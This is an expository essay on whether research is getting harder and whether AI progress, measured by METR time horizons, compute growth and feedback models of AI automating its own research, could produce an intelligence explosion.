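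Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, suggest another reason why good research may produce little growth. They found that R&D by US manufacturers had a larger effect on output in 2018 than in 1976, but rivals' research had also improved and made each firm's innovations obsolete sooner. Which explanation is right affects what extra researchers, human or artificial, could achieve. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers is the obvious remedy if Bloom and colleagues are right, but may not be if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

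### Daily life since 1870

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that daily life in the United States changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870 most families carried water indoors, heated with wood or coal and used an outdoor toilet. By 1970 nearly all had running water, electricity, a refrigerator and a television, and most had a car and a telephone. Gordon thinks later progress has been narrower, mainly in entertainment, communication and information. He gives the example of travel, which sped up from the horse to the jet airliner by 1958 and then stopped getting faster.

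In an earlier paper, Gordon asked whether readers would rather keep running water and indoor toilets along with the electronics of 2002, or give up the plumbing and keep everything invented in the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad. He expected everyone to keep the plumbing. The example makes his point vividly, but few decades of inventions would win against one of the most useful inventions of all time.

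Productivity figures are a better test. The first three rows are Gordon's, and the last uses official US figures for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 2019–2025 | about 2% | 35 years |

Growth in total factor productivity fell further, from 1.9% a year in 1920–1970 to 0.6% in 1970–1994. It recovered to 1.0% in 1994–2004, as firms adopted computers and the internet, then dropped to 0.4% in 2004–2014.

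These numbers fit one great wave of productivity growth better than a century of rapid growth. Output per hour grew only slightly faster in 1870–1920 than it has since 1970, even though the electric light, the petrol car and the aeroplane date from the earlier period. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the largest gains came after 1920. The gains from recent inventions could be similarly delayed.

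Gordon expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. He also bet the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that growth would average no more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. By 2025 Gordon was losing the bet, with growth averaging slightly more than 1.8%. Still, even 2% a year is well below the rate of 1920–1970. *Draft for comment*, an essay on whether ideas getting harder to find must lead to stagnation, contrasts Gordon's pessimism with the economist Tyler Cowen's view that the slowdown is temporary.

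The best reply to Gordon is that economic statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. Search engines, maps and video calls are often free, so they add little to measured output. Wholesale price indexes also generally fail to capture rapid price falls in new technology, according to *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021), which gives DNA sequencing as a case where researchers can measure the fall directly.

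But the missing value would have to be very large. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that if US productivity had not slowed after 2004, output in 2015 would have been nearly $3 trillion higher, or over $8,000 per person. Estimates of the value of free digital services were much lower. Statisticians also missed a great deal in the past, such as the benefits of antibiotics and clean water, so mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if it has got worse. Mismeasurement probably accounts for some of the gap, but not most of it.

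### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, put the peak of innovation much earlier than Gordon did. His *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. Assuming that innovation follows a bell curve as technology approaches an "economic limit", he calculated that technology had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

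Innovations per person can fall while the total number per year rises. Huebner's fitted curve implies just over 20 important events a year in 1873 and about 35 in 2003, because population grew faster than the rate per person fell. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected that innovators were a shrinking share of the world's people. Much of the population growth was in poor countries where people had little chance to do research, so the rate per person is weak evidence of how hard researchers found their work.

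The list is also a problem because a history book has limited space and cannot give each new decade as many more entries as the growth of science might justify. On the other hand, the usual bias towards recent events should have worked against Huebner's result. He also thought the list overrepresented recent decades, since it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions.

Huebner turned to patents granted to US residents to avoid relying on someone's choice of events. Patents per head peaked in 1916. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that the rate had fallen to half its peak by 1985 but was back to 75% by 1999. The futurist John Smart looked up later figures and found it at 95%, in a review quoted in the forum discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005). In 2019 US residents received about 510 patents per million people, compared with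 fewer than 400 at the 1916 peak. Patents are a weak measure of progress, but Huebner chose them to check his theory, and their recovery does not fit his bell curve.

Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) also reports Smart's argument that machines now make many innovations that people neither see nor count. A modern car, for example, contains thousands of small improvements that its driver never notices. Huebner answered that an innovation historians don't notice is probably minor, whether a person or a machine produced it. That is fair for a single improvement, but many small ones can add up to a large change. Computing got most of its gains this way, and a list of events would record only a few of them.

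### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, examines how later work cites innovations rather than how many there are. It covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Its "CD index" is based on the idea that later authors cite a paper without its sources if it replaces earlier work, and cite both if it builds on that work.

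Suppose that within five years ten papers cite an article but none of its references, four cite both, and six cite only the references. The index is (10 − 4) / (10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3. It ranges from −1, when everyone who cites the article also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references. The average index for papers fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field, and the average for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010.

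Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* presents this as a fall in innovation of at least 90%, which goes too far because the index measures only a pattern of citations. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so much of the fall in the average came from growth in the number of other papers. Reference lists have also become longer, so later authors are more likely to cite one of an article's sources, which can lower the article's score.

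The most serious criticism concerns the data. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science (2024)* points to papers and patents for which the database lists no references. Later work can't be recorded as citing the sources of such a document, so it gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these documents do have references that the database failed to record, and such gaps are more common for older documents. This can greatly lower the average score over time without any change in science. For example, if 30% of entries have a false score of 1 and the others average 0.02, the overall average is 0.31. If only 2% have a false score, the average is 0.04, which is 87% lower.

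A plotting mistake had hidden these entries from the original charts. The critics attribute the reported decline to these entries, and found the same decline when they shuffled the citations randomly. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing the faulty entries. Disruptiveness may therefore have fallen somewhat, but the original estimate of a drop of more than 90% is unreliable.

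### The complexity brake and linear science

In the 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against a singularity on the grounds that research gets harder as it advances. They called this the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more detail they find and the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They concluded that neither brain science nor AI research was likely to produce human-level AI by 2045.

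Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that guides its growth contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. This limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes the more basic criticism that Allen and Greaves's article gives no measure of progress in either field. Even if each step is harder than the last, that alone doesn't show whether researchers will reach the singularity before 2045. AI has since advanced quickly without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the growing difficulty of brain science has mattered less than Allen and Greaves thought.

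The AI researcher François Chollet went further in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), claiming that science advances linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but he argued that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen later asked physicists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, and the physicists rated those from the 1910s to 1930s above most later ones. These ratings support Chollet's impression of physics, though the ratings for chemistry and medicine rose slightly.

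Chollet explained the pattern with a simulation. He gave a field 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the discoveries with the most impact that their effort allowed. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing resources would just cancel it out, leaving linear progress.

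Chollet's numbers don't fit an exponential decline, under which the third researcher would have achieved only about 120. They are much closer to a rule in which total impact grows with the square root of total effort. That rule predicts 332 for the second researcher and 255 for the third. It also means that four times the effort gives twice the impact, so exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate. Progress slows further only once researchers have made most of the field's discoveries. The simulation therefore supports diminishing returns but not linear scientific progress.

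He recognised that new fields keep opening, as computer science did, but assumed that these openings also get harder to find. Counting discoveries, or ranking their importance, may be the wrong way to measure progress, however. The transistor was one discovery, and its effect kept growing for decades as engineers improved it. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short essay, adds that people also get better at finding ideas, with better tools and more researchers. On this view, growth depends on whether research improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and over most of history it did. The figures for the US since 1970 suggest that the difficulty can also rise faster than research improves.

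Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. He assumed that each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total it can learn is then finite, so its speed levels off. Its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. This result follows from the assumed exponential decline, which his simulation did not produce. Chollet also allowed that progress might be exponential at first if many large discoveries remained.

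## Measured progress in AI

Aviation had official speed records almost from the start, but AI researchers had to invent a metric before they could chart progress over a long period. Most AI tests give a score out of 100, which leaves little room to measure improvement once the best models get nearly everything right. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

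### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people nine minutes, converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and making a program that tests financial trades run 30 times as fast took eight hours. A computer scored every task.

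Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits this curve to each model's results:

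p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results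 on the rest.

### From minutes to days

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, put the best model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. That is more than ten doublings in six years, or one about every seven months. The paper projected that, if the trend continued, the time horizon would reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

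Progress since then has been much faster. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached only about seven hours by then.

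A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings, or tenfold growth, in a year. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so reaching it would take 6.2 doublings. The table shows when growth from November 2026 would reach 2,000 hours at different doubling times. The doubling time in the middle row is based only on the rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, instead of METR's fitted trend.

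| Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.2 months | 7-fold | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | June 2028 | July 2030 |

An error in today's time horizon would have little effect on these dates. If the true horizon is half as long, the fastest trend reaches each length one doubling, or 3.6 months, later. A tenfold overestimate would delay the dates by a year. The dates depend much more on whether the doubling time stays the same.

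### Rising growth rate or change of slope?

The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first estimate. But when METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with 228 tasks, the results varied with the starting year, so the halving may not mean that the growth rate itself is rising, which is the strongest claim about progress.

| Models included | Estimate published | Doubling time (days) | 95% range |
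|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 2025 | 207 | 166–240 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 196 | not given |
| 2023 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 131 | 107–161 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 89 | not given |
| latest trend | November 2026 | about 110 | not given |

Growth was clearly faster after 2023 than before. But the latest doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January, so the growth rate doesn't seem to have kept rising. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, which can greatly affect the result. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

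METR also compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A logistic curve was not useful because growth had not begun to slow. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a separate machine-learning benchmark, finds that a single curve fits the period from June 2023 to February 2026 well. These results point more to a change of slope around 2023 or 2024 than to a steadily rising growth rate.

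A single change also has a plausible cause. From late 2024, AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Because companies had spent little on it before, they could increase that spending much faster than their total training budgets. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of those budgets, spending on it can grow only as fast as they do, and the time horizon may return to a slower trend.

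A hyperbola would still be hard to rule out. A smooth curve through the seven-month and 3.6-month figures requires the doubling time to halve with about every eight doublings of the time horizon. If that pattern continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours around April 2028 and become infinite in 2030. The exponential reaches 2,000 hours only five or six months later than the hyperbola, which is too small a gap to tell the curves apart before the horizon reaches that length.

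Unlike a ship's tonnage, a time horizon can become infinite, because it is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes most tasks however long they are, its success rate never falls that low and its time horizon has no finite value. Kwa and colleagues note that this could be true of an AI with general human-level ability. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could match skilled contractors at this kind of work, which would matter enormously, but it would not make the AI infinitely capable.

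Broader measures of ability give mixed evidence of recent acceleration. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 16.4 points a year for OpenAI's models since August 2025, on the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a larger change at Anthropic, where METR found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

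In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. But those models add only a few data points from one company, and part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its rivals.

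The history of flight shows that a few years of faster growth guarantee little about later growth. The speed record doubled fastest in its first decade. Its growth then slowed for forty years and sped up again just before the record stopped rising.

### Why test scores flatten

A score with a maximum of 100% has to stop growing, even if the ability it measures keeps improving. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A score of 5% can double only four times without passing 100%.

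Converting the scores to odds removes the 100% ceiling. A model that solves 5% of the problems has odds of 1 to 19, and one that solves 97.6% has odds of about 41 to 1. That is a 770-fold rise in 14 months, or a doubling about every six weeks. If the odds had doubled at that steady pace, the score would have climbed from 5% to 50% in the first six months. Six more months of the same growth after September 2026 would add about two points. A chart of the scores would look like an S-curve flattening near 100%, even though the odds kept doubling.

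Odds are only one possible scale, and a benchmark's problems may jump in difficulty at some point, so we can't conclude that mathematical ability itself doubled every six weeks. But a leveling off of scores near the top of a test isn't evidence that AI has slowed down.

The time horizon has no upper limit, but the length of the test tasks limits how much of it can be measured. METR's January set had no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 that took eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a range from five to 66. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that set, so it needed harder tasks for its November update.

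Near this limit, the choice of curve also has odd effects. METR (2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the figure to about seven hours, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few of them.

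These problems affect the trend less than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results after allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth in AI's time horizon look too slow.

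### Tidy tasks and real work

A task that a computer can score has a clear goal and a definite end, but much office work has neither. METR's tasks also involve no other people or AI systems to work with or against, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

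METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models were improving at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau. This is good evidence against the claim that progress exists only on the neatest tasks, but it answers Witkin less well because even the messy tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

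A model's time horizon also depends on which people are timed on the tasks. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, because they had to learn how the code worked. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. So an eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer eight hours, which someone who already knows the project could finish in perhaps an hour.

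Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that a graph based on it can't show whether AI is reliable. METR replies that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with 207 at 50%. It doesn't report figures for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, and one faulty task could distort the result.

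AI companies have since published data on real work, which is a better test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80% success, AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

METR's formula provides a check on the OpenAI figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of tasks that the company's agents, AI systems that work on their own, completed without help.

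| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon thus doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. That difference is within the gap between contractors and maintainers, so familiarity with the work could explain most of it.

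At 80% success, the same figures give a task length of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that rate, it would double in a year and a half. Both doubling times are rough estimates from two points each, but the second agrees with Naam's. At OpenAI, AI seems to have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. METR's finding that performance improves at the same rate by both standards may therefore not apply outside its benchmark.

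OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they now assign vaguer or harder ones, the company's success rates understate the progress.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It isn't yet clear how quickly models are improving at this kind of work, because there is no long series of past results.

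AI progress also looks less impressive when measured by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. METR tried it in July 2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cut cost about $2,500 of human work. With up to $10,000 to spend, the best two AI models cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. People were better value on any budget above $3,300. This was a single contest, and newer models have come out since.

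### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even an AI that could do the work might take decades to change the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital or bank has to test a product, retrain its staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes.

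They are also sceptical of benchmarks. Passing the bar exam shows that an AI can answer exam questions, not that it can do a lawyer's daily work. In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, was not surprised that the models fell short on them, and said the subject needs far more study.

The economic data so far fit this view. World output is growing by about 3% a year or less, while the time horizon grows tenfold. But slow adoption in hospitals and banks is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few AI companies that adopt their own tools almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a forecast for the economy much better than it supports a limit on how capable AI can become.

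### Compute, money and algorithms

Time horizons could have grown because AI companies found better methods or because they spent more. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the main inputs had been growing.

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the largest models | 2010–2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2016–2024 | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
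| Efficiency of training methods | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

The cost in the second row explains part of the growth in the first, and the rest came mainly from cheaper computation and longer training. Efficiency is a separate measure of how much less computation a language model needs to reach the same performance as before. Its doubling time is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months.

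"Effective" computation, which is computation multiplied by efficiency, has grown by an estimated factor of about 13 a year. Before 2024 the time horizon grew only about threefold a year, so inputs had to grow much faster than the result, as in the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. Since then the time horizon has grown almost as fast as the estimates for effective computation.

Rapid doubling of inputs has ended before. Kwa and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis showing that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than 11-fold a year. Epoch AI's longer series shows much slower growth. The rates differ partly because OpenAI selected record-setting models, but 11-fold annual growth would also have quickly become unaffordable.

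Cost also limits the present trend. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a single run would cost about $100 trillion by 2040, close to the world's current annual economic output. Spending growth must slow long before then, as NASA's did in the 1960s.

Limited supplies of electricity and chips could slow AI progress sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that by 2030 companies could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, enough to continue growth of about fourfold a year. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits, and the training run would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. By this forecast, the physical limits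 would take effect around or after the date when the current time horizon trend would reach a working year.

A pause in spending growth would slow progress without stopping it. If spending stayed at its present level while computation per dollar kept improving by 49% a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective computation would grow about fourfold a year instead of 13-fold. If growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, the horizon would double every 6.4 months and reach 2,000 hours in early 2030 instead of October 2028. The slowdown could be greater, because efficiency might also improve more slowly, since researchers need computation to test new methods.

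METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It attributed most of the acceleration there by October 2026 to AI's own contribution to research. Marcus credits much of the recent gain in AI to tools around the models, such as programs that run and check the code the models write.

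## AI that speeds up AI research

Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument doesn't depend on any historical trend. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it has an unstated step, which is that the better machine must then design a better one still, and so on for many rounds.

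That step can fail because, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine twice as good at research may still need longer to produce the next doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute Good's "unquestionably" for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the machines' ability or the difficulty of the research.

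### The feedback model

The model that Bloom and colleagues used for chips and crops can also describe this loop. Written as a rate of change, it is

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · H

where A is the level of technology, H is research effort, δ is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so H rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes c·A^(1−β), where c is a constant. It rises with A if β is below 1, which means that the returns to research, 1/β, exceed 1. If the returns are below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

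The table follows five doublings of A, starting with one that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Returns of 2 | Returns of 1 | Returns of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| Total | 34 months | 5 years | 31 years |

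The software ends up 32 times as efficient in every column. With returns of 2, all later doublings together take only seven more months, so the equation reaches infinity after about 41 months. With returns of ½, progress is only linear even though AI does all the research.

Automation would also cause an initial jump in research capacity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million human researchers (range: two million to 200 million), while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Such a jump would speed up research at once, but whether research then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to further research.

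High returns aren't enough to make growth accelerate without a complete feedback loop. Chip density has returns of about 5, yet it grew at a steady rate, because better chips ran better design software but did not replace the people who designed them. The closest historical case of a complete loop is Kremer's, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas. We can estimate returns from history, but we can't learn from it what happens when a technology takes over its own research, because none has done so before.

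Even with high returns, AI capability might never approach infinity as the equation predicts, because the equation assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to train and test a new model first. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. If every generation took three months, capability would be finite at every date, however large each improvement was, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

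Training the largest models can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

### Estimates for software

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, as reported by Chan and colleagues, are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

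Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. They replaced H in the equation with H^λ, where λ measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time. The returns are then λ/β. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

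This result needs caution because the same series of doublings reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes just before the equation breaks down. The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that the pace less than doubles, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and the returns stay the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

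The data have other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers use a lot of computation. If computing power accounted for half of the measured returns, the central estimates would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would fade.

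The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers. One brilliant researcher may solve a problem that any number of mediocre ones can't.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler method, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers and the computing power available for experiments, which gives returns of about 1, the dividing line. But the estimates of efficiency growth they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all methods combined. If effort still triples each year, those estimates give returns from about 0.4 to 2.1.

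Older evidence comes from software in general. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a detailed 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence was inconclusive. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), they argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate AI progress.

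Most of these central estimates are at or above 1, compared with about a third for the US economy as a whole. They make an acceleration plausible, but they are too rough to show that the returns exceed 1.

### What could stop the loop

The model already accounts for the most familiar objection to Good's argument, that ideas get harder to find, because β measures this effect. Falling research productivity would therefore refute his argument only if productivity fell faster than the AI workforce grew.

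A shortage of computing power is a more serious problem. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, ten times the labour then produces only about 3.2 times the effort, and returns must exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate.

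The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't remove this constraint by itself, because it makes the final training runs more productive as well as the experiments. The best reply is that researchers can already use very small experiments to predict how well some methods will work at larger scale, and AI might improve those predictions. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

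Another possible limit is that some improvements to AI software work only on larger computers. In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available computing power, and progress then stops until companies build more. A less troubling possible explanation for the pattern is that researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed amount of computing power, because companies have been expanding theirs quickly.

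Training data could run short too. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can partly replace this text in coding and mathematics, and probably in much of AI research. In biology, training would have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments.

Some tasks may also still need people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models an economy in which producing goods or ideas takes many different tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that machines can't do, and these hold back growth. Continued automation can therefore lead to ordinary, steady growth. But the model allows explosive growth under some conditions, such as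 when machines take over all the tasks in research.

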